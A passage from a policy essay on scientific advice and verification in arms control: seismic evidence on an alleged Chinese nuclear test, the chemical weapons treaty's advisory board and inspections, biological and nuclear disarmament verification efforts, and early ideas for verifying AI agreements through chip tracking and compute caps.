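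Floyd first said that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and that these data alone were not enough to establish the cause with confidence (CTBTO (2026)). The statements are compatible, but each side could quote the one that suited it. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that the station that recorded the events was in Kazakhstan. It may well be the station that negotiators moved towards the Chinese border in 1996.

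JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, reports that NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, estimated the events at 3 to 15 tonnes. If that estimate assumes an explosion packed tightly in rock, and the signal is roughly proportional to yield, a test of 30 to 150 tonnes could have produced the same signal in a cavity that weakened it tenfold. With stronger decoupling, the test could have been several hundred tonnes. The American claim is therefore physically possible, but the records do not show that there was any nuclear explosion.

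The reported locations count somewhat against the claim. They are about 60 kilometres apart, and JIIA places them more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, although positions for such weak events may be inaccurate. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American research institute CSIS, found no seismic signal at the site itself in the databases it searched.

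On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the American nuclear security agency. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion took place in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test.

An on-site inspection might provide better evidence about the events of 2020. Any xenon would be long gone, but inspectors could still look for a cavity and drill for radioactive debris. Floyd pointed out that the treaty's procedures for disputed claims and smaller explosions can be used only once it is in force. The United States, China and the other seven states would have to ratify it first, and Washington would then need 30 votes on the Council to approve an inspection.

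## 1980s to today: science advice in the chemical weapons treaty

Negotiators drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same Geneva forum as the test-ban treaty, but they had no equivalent of that treaty's Group of Scientific Experts. They finished the text in September 1992, and it came into force in April 1997. The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), which now advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), first met in September 1998, so it played no part in the negotiations. Delegates got their technical information from national laboratories, trial inspections and the chemical industry.

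The treaty's negotiators needed a lot of scientific advice, because factories make many of the ingredients of chemical weapons for ordinary purposes. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Inspectors would have to enter working plants whose owners had broken no rules and had trade secrets to protect. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) pointed out that IAEA inspectors account for only three materials, plutonium, thorium and uranium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would have to look for far more substances, using many kinds of instrument.

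### Advice from national laboratories

Some delegations brought their own chemists. Jack Ooms, who ran the main Dutch laboratory for defence against chemical weapons, advised the Dutch delegation from 1969 until the negotiations ended more than 20 years later. According to an obituary printed with Carpenter's 1999 article on the SAB, no other delegation had an adviser who served throughout.

Finland concentrated on how to take and analyse samples. Like the seismologists, its chemists could start before there was a treaty. They published their methods in a series of "blue books", and a Finnish chemist presented the thirteenth to the Conference on Disarmament (1988). Another that year set out standard operating procedures. The aim was for two laboratories with the same sample to get the same answer, since a government accused of making nerve gas would certainly question the analysis. Finland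 later organised tests in which laboratories in different countries analysed identical samples. The OPCW still requires laboratories to pass such tests before it sends them samples from inspections.

Other questions were hard to answer in a laboratory. Canada (1987) tried to estimate the staff and equipment that an international inspectorate would need, but found them very difficult to quantify without trial inspections at existing facilities.

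### Trial inspections

By March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had held mock inspections at their own chemical plants, according to *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989). Up to 15 more countries planned to do the same within weeks and then exchange their findings.

The American trial took place over three days that February at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia. The plant's owner, the Akzo Chemical Corporation, had volunteered. The plant made chemicals that could also be used in weapons, so it would face regular inspections under the treaty. Officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acted as the inspectors, under an agreement with the Chemical Manufacturers Association. They wanted to test inspection techniques and get companies used to visits.

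Greco drew on the reports that governments sent to Geneva after such trials. Several reports concluded that inspectors could settle problems over trade secrets quickly only if they and the plant's staff cooperated. This finding was useful for routine visits, but the trials could not show what would happen without cooperation, because the inspectors usually came from the host's own government and companies that volunteered for inspection were unlikely to be hiding chemical weapons.

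Britain tried something harder in four trials at military sites. It used "random selective access", in which inspectors choose which places to enter but can enter only some of them. Suppose inspectors may enter eight of a site's 40 buildings. They have a 20 percent chance of finding evidence kept in one building. If a weapons programme has left traces in four buildings, they have about a 60 percent chance of entering at least one of them. The host cannot steer inspectors away from a particular building, but most of the site stays closed. Britain concluded that inspectors could work effectively even where nuclear weapons were stored, without learning the site's secrets.

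That result was relevant to a dispute about "challenge inspections", which a state could demand if it suspected another of cheating. The United States had proposed them in 1984. By 1991, according to Greco, American officials were increasingly inclined to keep a limited right to refuse them, for fear of exposing military secrets. East Germany tested such an inspection at a chemical plant and submitted its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990).

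The treaty does not include a right of refusal. Instead, it gives the inspected state "managed access", meaning the right to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons while still showing that it complies. The state may cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computers, and it may ask the inspectors to limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also propose random selective access, the method from the British trials.

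### Schedules and routine inspections

The treaty bans any toxic chemical made or used as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. The lists, called schedules, determine what states must declare and how closely inspectors look. The trials probably influenced inspection methods more than the choice of chemicals to list, which depended mainly on how dangerous a substance was and how much of it industry used. The table gives the four categories and the OPCW's inspections in 2025, from its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

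| Category | Chemicals | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and others with very few peaceful uses | Sarin, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals in large amounts | Many ordinary products | 130 |

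Negotiators added the last category after a long argument. In the drafts of the late 1980s, routine inspections covered only a small fraction of chemical plants, although many of the rest could have switched to making weapons. West Germany proposed that states register all their chemical plants and let the inspectorate make spot checks. Diplomats told Lewis that this could mean several thousand inspections a year, which they considered impractical. Britain preferred to give each country a quota of inspections that it could demand in any other country. In 1992, Australia held a trial inspection at the kind of plant these proposals would have opened to inspection.

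Chemical industry associations met regularly with negotiators in Geneva, and at a meeting in June 1991 they submitted joint proposals on inspection. CEFIC, the European federation, wanted any extra inspections to check only that plants were not making Schedule 1 chemicals, while most Western governments wanted to include Schedules 2 and 3. The final text is fairly close to CEFIC's position, since inspections of the "other" plants aim particularly to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. The OPCW chooses these plants partly at random. Greco had favoured random selection over national quotas because the operators of a randomly chosen plant need not feel accused.

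Companies also wanted a written agreement for each plant, specifying in advance what inspectors could see. Sweden objected that this would cost too much and proposed dropping the agreements so that inspectors could cover more plants. As a compromise, the treaty normally requires agreements for Schedule 2 plants but not for Schedule 3 or the others.

### The inspections nobody has requested

The treaty includes a strong form of challenge inspection. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block it by a three-quarters vote of all its members, or 31 of 41. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 members vote for it.

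No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force. Part of the reason was clear in 1989, when diplomats told Lewis that China, India and Brazil saw a challenge as an accusation of cheating, and that neutral countries did not want to challenge their neighbours. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might appear to clear the suspect. The suspect also has time to remove evidence, because it can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

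States have used milder procedures instead of challenge inspections. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia for clarification after concluding that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that the Council forwarded the request and kept the matter on its agenda. In Syria, OPCW staff have used negotiated visits to work on 26 problems they have identified with the government's declarations since 2014, of which 19 remained unresolved in March 2026. The OPCW cannot begin a challenge inspection itself, even when its own experts suspect a violation.

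An unused procedure may still deter cheating, since a government planning a secret factory cannot be sure that its rivals won't use it. But nobody can measure this effect, and it probably weakens with each crisis in which no government uses the procedure.

### A vague proposal from France

France first suggested a scientific council in 1987, arguing that new science could undermine the future treaty's inspections. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the idea was too vague for anybody to object to, since it specified no membership, budget or powers and the treaty itself was still an outline. Two years later France added the argument that science crosses national boundaries and could provide an objective assessment.

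As delegations drafted the treaty, they began to disagree about who would control the council's advice, so they kept the wording loose. Under Article VIII, the OPCW's Director-General sets up a Scientific Advisory Board so that he can give the member states and their governing bodies "specialized advice in areas of science and technology". The article does not specify how far the board may address states directly, and it does not require anyone to act on the board's advice.

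The disagreement returned as soon as officials tried to write the board's terms of reference. The commission that prepared for the OPCW from 1993 to 1997 failed to agree on them. But the treaty already required a board, so states could argue only about its design. After a specially appointed facilitator consulted the states, they adopted the terms in December 1997.

Vagueness had postponed the quarrel until nobody could prevent the board's creation, but it also left the OPCW without a board for its first 17 months. Negotiators of a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty were more cautious, and their 2001 draft left whether to create a science board to a later decision. Those talks collapsed for other reasons, and the biological treaty still had no such board when The Trench compared the two treaties.

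### How advice reaches governments

The Director-General appoints the SAB's 25 members and its temporary working groups, and is also the intermediary between them and governments. A working group reports to the board, the board reports to the Director-General, and the Director-General sends states a response saying which advice he supports. In 2025, for example, the board published the report of its thirty-ninth session on 4 April. The Director-General responded on 10 June in OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), in time for the Council's July meeting.

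The Director-General can act on some advice within his budget and powers. Advice that would change states' obligations needs a decision by the Council or by the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all member states. The board's chair often briefs these bodies but has no vote in them. They may postpone a recommendation indefinitely.

Money also limits the board. Under the 1997 decision, the OPCW paid for one meeting a year and allowed others only if they cost it nothing, so the board has repeatedly asked states for voluntary contributions. The European Union and the United States paid for its recent working group on artificial intelligence, and China hosted one of the meetings. Donors could in principle steer the board towards subjects they care about, although this is less of a worry when rival states share the costs.

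The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is more independent than the Group of Scientific Experts was, because its members do not speak for governments. It has also lasted longer, and a new member can read nearly three decades of earlier advice. But governments had often paid for what the seismologists were testing, and they have no comparable stake in the board's reports. *Truth, science and chemical weapons* (Smallwood, 2023), a doctoral thesis based partly on a long placement at the OPCW, found that experts' influence depended on institutional support as well as on the forum they worked in, and that states used science to speed up policy, slow it down or change the subject.

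### Ricin, salts and fermentation

The board's early advice dealt with definitions. Ricin, a poison in castor beans, is listed in Schedule 1, so on a strict reading every mill that pressed castor oil was producing a chemical weapons agent. Many chemicals exist both as a "free base" and as a salt made by combining that base with an acid, but the schedules often named only one form. The treaty also required plants to declare certain chemicals "produced by synthesis", and it was unclear whether this covered chemicals made with living cells.

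In April 1999 the board reported on all three. It advised against treating ordinary castor-oil mills as Schedule 1 producers. Carpenter reports that a majority saw no reason to distinguish salts from the free base, since rules on morphine have always covered morphine sulphate. One dissenting view was that the board might need more data. The board saw no scientific reason to exclude biological production from "synthesis".

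The Director-General accepted the advice on ricin and salts and recommended that the Conference endorse it. He only forwarded the board's conclusion on synthesis and invited the Council to consider it. The Conference postponed all three questions until May 2000, when it exempted the castor-oil mills.

Ricin was the easy case because the advice spared companies paperwork. A broad reading of "synthesis", by contrast, would have subjected biotechnology plants and perhaps breweries to declarations and inspections. That probably mattered more to governments than the chemistry, on which there was little disagreement. The question was still open when the board's working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology took it up again and reported in 2014.

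### The 2015 report on verification

In 2013 a working group began a broader review of how the OPCW checks compliance. Its June 2015 report recommended that the staff take a more analytical approach and use all the information they could verify, instead of relying so heavily on states' own declarations. It also urged the OPCW to manage that information better. The IAEA had relied on declarations in much the same way, and its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991.

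The board tried to make the advice hard for states to overlook. Its chair briefed them that October, and OPCW's public documents include a separate paper listing the action proposed for them. The advice led to gradual change inside the organisation but no overhaul of the inspection system. The staff could improve databases and try new equipment on their own, but only states could agree to disclose more or accept new uses of outside information. States that worried about foreign intelligence had little reason to agree to either. In 2026 another SAB working group was still recommending a system to convert all declarations, old and new, into searchable records.

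### New nerve agents

In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Using it was already illegal, but Novichoks were not on the schedules, so the treaty's rules for declaring and inspecting Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to them. On 2 May the Director-General asked states for information about new types of nerve agent, and also asked the SAB for advice.

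The board replied that summer. The OPCW's public list of SAB documents includes the request to states but not the board's reply, so outsiders cannot compare the advice with what states decided. There was a reason for discretion, since people can learn what to make from a listed chemical's structure.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the attack, at first opposed the proposal and submitted its own list. In November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The additions, the first changes to the schedules since the treaty came into force, took effect in June 2020. The board may have helped governments define the chemicals, but the attack gave them the motive to act, and a deal that included both lists made consensus possible.

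The board's chairman at the time was Christopher Timperley, a scientist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. He was appointed to the board in 2013 (Timperley, 2022, *Science and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). His laboratory had identified the Salisbury poison for the British government. There is no sign that this affected the board's advice, and a board without defence scientists would know much less about nerve agents. But even though members serve as individuals, other governments can still see who employs them.

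### Chemicals that act on the nervous system

Some drugs, such as the opioid fentanyl, can make people unconscious by acting on the central nervous system. The treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and some governments thought this might permit police to spray such drugs at armed groups. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas of this kind into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of people. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

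The SAB advised states in 2012 that "non-lethal" was the wrong word for these chemicals, because any chemical's toxicity depends on the dose. Nobody can control how much each person in a crowded room inhales, and a dose that puts one person to sleep can kill another. The board returned to the subject in 2017, when its chair spoke at an event during the Conference. By 2018 it considered the technical discussion exhausted and saw no point in repeating it unless the facts changed.

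Scientists could not settle the remaining question of how to interpret the treaty. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19*, an academic policy paper, called on states to suspend all work on such weapons until the OPCW reached a collective view. In December 2021 the Conference voted by 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement under the treaty. Russia and China voted against the decision. Opponents argued that supporters were changing the treaty through a majority vote.

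The board's advice gave the majority a sound technical argument, but the decision still took almost a decade. The vote settled less than a consensus would have, because the states most likely to disagree rejected the decision. The decision also added no declarations or inspections, so the OPCW has no routine way to check whether a police force is keeping such a weapon.

### Artificial intelligence in chemistry

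The board first noticed the growth of shared chemical databases in 2012 and gave artificial intelligence a section in its 2018 review. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW follow the subject closely. The Director-General then set up a temporary working group for 2025, with 15 members from 14 countries. The group met three times in person, held calls every two weeks and heard 26 presentations, then published 16 recommendations in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

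The group found that AI was already changing the chemistry that matters to the treaty. Software can plan a synthesis by working backwards from a target molecule to starting materials, and it can predict a molecule's toxicity. Chemists use these tools to find drugs faster, but someone could also use them to design a poison with less time and expertise. The experts paid particular attention to automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have traditionally looked for skilled people, equipment and suspicious purchases in the same place. With a remote laboratory, the person giving the instructions may be in another country and know little chemistry.

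The OPCW's experts recommended keeping a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, especially those that do not check who their customers are, and developing warning signs of misuse, such as unusual queries or the rapid development of new chemical ingredients. Both ideas are sensible, but a drug company's chemists make unusual queries every day, so authorities relying on such signs would face the same choice between missed violations and false alarms as the test-ban seismologists. The OPCW can only try to persuade software companies to cooperate, so governments would have to impose any binding rules.

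Several recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. AI could search declarations for inconsistencies, analyse satellite images before a mission and help identify chemicals from instrument readings, with a human expert checking the results. The group also suggested using AI to look for unknown ways of making existing chemical weapons, particularly from ingredients that the treaty does not control. This might help inspectors prepare, but a catalogue of such methods would also be very useful to anyone trying to make the weapons. The OPCW reported blocking more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between the Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026.

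In their briefing *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) explained that the group confined itself to technical questions and left political ones to the Director-General and states. The OPCW published the group's report on 3 March 2026, before the full board had formally adopted it or the Director-General had endorsed it. A week later, the Director-General told the Council that states needed the information as a basis for discussion. Governments received the advice much sooner than by the usual route, which suits a subject that changes every few months, but without the full board's approval.

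At that meeting the OPCW's staff briefed the Council on the work, and 18 delegations spoke under the agenda item on new technologies. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report. According to the OPCW's record of the session, the Council took no decision under that item. Money may be the next obstacle, because the group wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers. Late payments by member states forced the organisation to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025, and the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026.

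## 1992 to today: expert groups that did not lead to a verified treaty

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, has no inspectors or science board. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. Experts have done useful technical work on how to verify this treaty, and others have done the same for nuclear disarmament, but neither effort has yet led to a verified treaty.

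### VEREX and its 21 measures

The convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose, which inspectors cannot measure. Zanders, writing in VERTIC's *Trust & Verify* (July 2025), traces this purpose-based approach to the League of Nations. Its committees considered defining chemical weapons by a list, by toxicity or by chemical structure, but rejected all three because scientific advances would soon make them outdated. A definition based on purpose avoids that problem.

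Measuring quantities does not help inspectors much either. IAEA inspectors can look for a missing 8 kg of plutonium, but a bacterial culture that doubles every half hour grows a million-fold in ten hours. A state could therefore keep a small vial and grow the rest when it wanted a weapon, using the same fermenters that make vaccines.

In September 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created VEREX, a group of governmental experts open to all of them. The United States doubted that anyone could verify the convention, so as a compromise the experts were asked to identify and examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", but not to negotiate. They held four two-week sessions between March 1992 and September 1993 under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth. During that time Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme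 in breach of the convention.

The experts assessed 21 measures.

| Place | Method | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off site | Monitoring information | Publications; legislation; data on transfers; information sharing between states |
| Off site | Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| Off site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off site | Inspection from outside | Sampling; observation; auditing |
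| On site | Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| On site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| On site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident staff |

The mandate set six criteria for judging each measure. The experts had to consider how much information it would provide, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, and whether it could clear up an ambiguity. They also had to consider the staff and equipment it needed, its financial, legal and safety implications, and its effect on research and trade secrets.

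The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying. A satellite can photograph a building but not the contents of its fermenters. Sampling can identify anthrax, but a laboratory may legitimately keep it for vaccine work. The experts thought combining measures could work better, for example by using interviews, visual inspection, auditing and sampling during the same visit. In their consensus report, they described the measures as useful "to varying degrees" for increasing confidence in compliance.

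The value of combining verification measures depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose that declaration checks, trade records and a site visit would each expose 40 percent of illegal programmes. If they fail independently, the three together would expose 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. But a working vaccine plant might provide a convincing cover story for all three, and together they could then expose little more than 40 percent. VEREX described the measures' strengths and weaknesses in words and did not estimate detection probabilities.

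Inspections in Iraq soon provided some evidence for combining methods. UN inspectors first visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991, and Iraq told them it was a civilian factory. They later compared Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, with what its hospitals and laboratories could have used, and found tonnes unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The visits were enough only when combined with trade records. However, this took four years, and the inspectors had powers, imposed after a war, that few governments would accept in a treaty.

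### The protocol and the American objections

A special conference in 1994 considered the VEREX report and set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Tóth chaired this group too. By March 2001 he had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under this text, states would declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some declared sites at random, help clear up doubtful declarations and investigate suspected violations.

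On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with amendments. He argued that the protocol would neither improve the ability to verify compliance nor do much to deter a determined cheat. Many legitimate sites could make biological weapons, and a government could keep its illegal work away from the declared ones. He also argued that visits would put secrets at risk, including American defences against biological attack and drug companies' production methods. The United States was also concerned that the protocol would weaken national export controls.

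Supporters of the protocol, including European governments, replied that they wanted it to make cheating harder and that nobody had expected it to prove compliance. They argued that a cheating state would have to declare a site and risk a visit, or hide it and risk its discovery. Failure to declare a site would be a violation, and much easier to demonstrate than the purpose of a fermenter. On secrecy, they pointed out that the host could manage inspectors' access and that American chemical plants already received OPCW inspectors under similar rules.

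The reply to the objection about trade secrets was fairly strong, though a visitor may learn more from a company's proprietary microbe than from a common industrial chemical. The reply to the objection about detection was weaker, because it relied on a deterrent effect that nobody had measured. But the two American objections also conflicted, since more intrusive visits would have improved detection but exposed more secrets. American negotiators had themselves pressed for less intrusive visits.

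That September the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small germ-production plant built from commercially available equipment. The government said the work was defensive and legal. The report showed that the United States did have secrets to protect, but also why other countries might want visits, since Americans would probably have been alarmed to find such a plant in Iraq.

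In December 2001, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and the negotiations never resumed.

Because VEREX did not test its combinations of measures, the argument over detection was harder to settle. The United States could call the protocol too weak and the protocol's supporters could call it good enough, but neither had results from a realistic trial of the whole system. Such results might have narrowed the dispute, but they would probably not have changed the American decision, because better inspections would have strengthened the objection about secrecy.

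### The biological treaty without a science body

The treaty had 189 members by May 2025, but MacFaul, also in VERTIC's newsletter, notes that they still had no equivalent of the IAEA or OPCW and no agreed set of measures for monitoring compliance. Zanders adds that members could assess new science and draw conclusions from it only at review conferences, held about every five years.

Governments tried to fill both gaps in December 2022 by setting up a working group whose subjects include verification and a permanent mechanism for reviewing science. In December 2024 its members failed to agree on a package that would have created the science mechanism. The mechanism was a more modest aim than inspection, since a science board like the OPCW's would not have had to enter laboratories. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a government can hold up a reform it accepts to gain concessions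 on one it doesn't accept.

Interest in verification has nevertheless revived. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. This was a notable change of tone, since the United States had ended the protocol talks, but the system would still need data, and states have not agreed on what to disclose. VERTIC has been working through hypothetical cases of biological weapons production to find signs that monitors could look for, a question VEREX studied in 1992. In autumn 2025 the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the convention without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, so states still readily support the treaty in general terms.

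The next review conference is due by 2027. Until then, the main tool for checking an allegation of biological attack is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which draws on a list of experts nominated by governments. It investigates the use of weapons, not their production. MacFaul reports that nobody has yet invoked it to investigate a biological attack.

### VERTIC's attempt to copy the seismologists

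In 2017 VERTIC asked whether a group like the GSE could prepare for verifying nuclear disarmament. It held consultations in Austria, South Africa, Japan and Brazil, which by its own count had 63 participants in total. Norway paid for the project.

The first two meetings, in Vienna and Pretoria, brought together 33 people, half of them from governments. VERTIC reported that May that the participants thought scientists could do joint research while political conditions were poor. They wanted the mandate to come from the General Assembly, so that countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could take part on an equal footing. They also wanted its wording to be loose enough for both governments that favour immediate abolition and those that favour gradual steps. They recognised that they would first have to define "nuclear disarmament verification", in particular which stage of disarmament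 it covered. After all four consultations, the group's mandate, membership and activities were still undecided.

Those questions were harder than they had been for the GSE. The seismologists studied one kind of signal, while a disarmament group would have to deal with warheads, nuclear material, factories and missiles. It would also have to allow for disarmament by one country alone, by two together or by many under a treaty.

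Inspectors following a warhead from a missile to its destruction must know at every stage that it is the same object. They can use seals, tags and cameras, but each transfer gives the host a chance to substitute a fake. With eight transfers and a 2 percent chance of losing track at each, the chance of losing track at least once is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent. Even a perfect record of these transfers would not show that the first object was a real warhead, or that the state had declared all its warheads.

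### Objects that inspectors may not see

Readings that confirm an object is a warhead can also reveal its design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so these powers cannot simply show a design to an international team.

The usual solution is an "information barrier", which hides the instrument's readings and displays only a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on such systems in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. Their tests included checks of whether a container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as is typical of weapons material. The three parties developed equipment and draft legal terms but never put the system into use.

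An information barrier works only if both sides trust the instrument. Each side can examine its hardware and software before use, but neither wants to leave the other alone with it afterwards.

Secrecy also restricts research. In 2009, Britain and Norway practised a warhead inspection in which Norway played the nuclear-armed state and a cobalt-60 source was used in place of a warhead. They could test procedures for access and custody without revealing anything secret, but they could not test how well an instrument would recognise a real weapon.

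### From consultations to a UN group

The General Assembly had already approved a group of governmental experts in December 2016, by 175 votes to none. The group met in 2018 and 2019 and agreed on general principles. A second group met in 2022 and 2023. Its subjects included concepts, training and expertise, and the idea of a scientific and technical group, according to the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts*. Both groups discussed verification, but neither had a mandate to build and test a system.

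Brazil and Norway kept promoting the more technical body. The UN General Assembly resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) passed by 164 votes to one, with one abstention, and led to three informal meetings in 2025. Stott reports in VERTIC's newsletter that participants considered several models, including the GSE and the UN's climate panel. They wanted independent experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, and agreed that the group should not write a standard verification plan, because the details would depend on the treaty.

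The General Assembly created the group in late 2025 by 170 votes to two, with two abstentions. In the earlier committee vote (United Nations, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee*, 2025), Russia and the United States, which own more than four-fifths of the world's nuclear warheads, voted against, and Iran and Israel abstained. Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan voted in favour.

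The American delegate said that the United States shared the goal of better verification but objected to the cost. Egypt voted for the group but warned that nuclear-armed states could use verification studies as a pretext for delaying disarmament, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The UN was in a budget crisis, so cost may well have been a real concern. But cost does not explain why India, Russia and the United States also voted against the paragraph that lets dissenting experts record their own views, since a strict consensus rule would not have saved money. China, Israel and Morocco abstained on that paragraph.

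The new group has a fixed term, although supporters had hoped for a lasting institution. Under the resolution in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, it will hold four two-week sessions by September 2029, and the General Assembly may then extend it. Its suggested programme covers eight subjects, including declarations, the removal of warheads, the conversion of secret nuclear material and the closure of weapons plants. UNIDIR may provide technical help. A separate Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

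### What the test-ban group had

The largest difference is that the GSE's members could share their data. Earthquakes gave them seismic signals to practice on every day, and governments could send recordings abroad without revealing weapon designs. Biologists and warhead specialists have no comparable supply of harmless events, so they practice with factories offered by volunteers, imaginary cases and substitute materials such as cobalt.

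The GSE also had more time and the use of national equipment. VEREX met for a total of eight weeks, and the new nuclear group has eight weeks scheduled, one for each subject on its list. Governments could still support the nuclear group by paying for laboratory work and joint exercises between sessions, as they did for the GSE. The resolution allows states to join technical discussions voluntarily but does not require anyone to build or test equipment.

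Political support failed at different points in the two cases. VEREX had American and Russian experts, and negotiations followed within 16 months, but the United States later rejected the result. The nuclear group has no disarmament negotiation to support, and Russia and the United States, the two countries with the most warheads, voted against its creation. The GSE survived a long period without negotiations partly because Washington and Moscow kept sending experts and data. Both countries could still nominate candidates for the nuclear group, but they are not obliged to.

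## 2023 to 2026: what verifiers of an AI agreement would have to measure

AI verification researchers have an advantage over warhead specialists because the chips that an agreement would cover are commercial products. A university can rent one, run permitted and forbidden work on it, and publish the measurements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that checking rules on AI chips could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification. Governments would first need private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and an initial system, even an incomplete one, that they could extend quickly when they wanted to.

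What inspectors would have to measure depends on the rule. The table takes three sample rules.

| Rule | Measurable sign | Instruments | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chip-hours, electric current, network traffic | Records of use, sensors, repeating declared work | Designs and laboratory tests |
| Register of large data centres | Chips, cooling equipment, power use | Supply records, satellite images, location checks, inspections | Mostly usable now for large sites, poor for small hidden ones |
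| Safety evaluation before release | The identity of the model and its answers | Tests inside a sealed computing environment | Limited versions, with results that are hard to interpret |

The EU's AI Act already contains something like the first rule. It places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators rely on the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

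### Keeping track of chips

A chip register would resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. The manufacturer would give each chip an identity, and the register would record each transfer to the server maker, the distributor and the data centre. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC alone manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

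Existing chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the effectiveness of paper records alone as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership. Their study concerns American export controls and covers only methods that could be in use within about a year.

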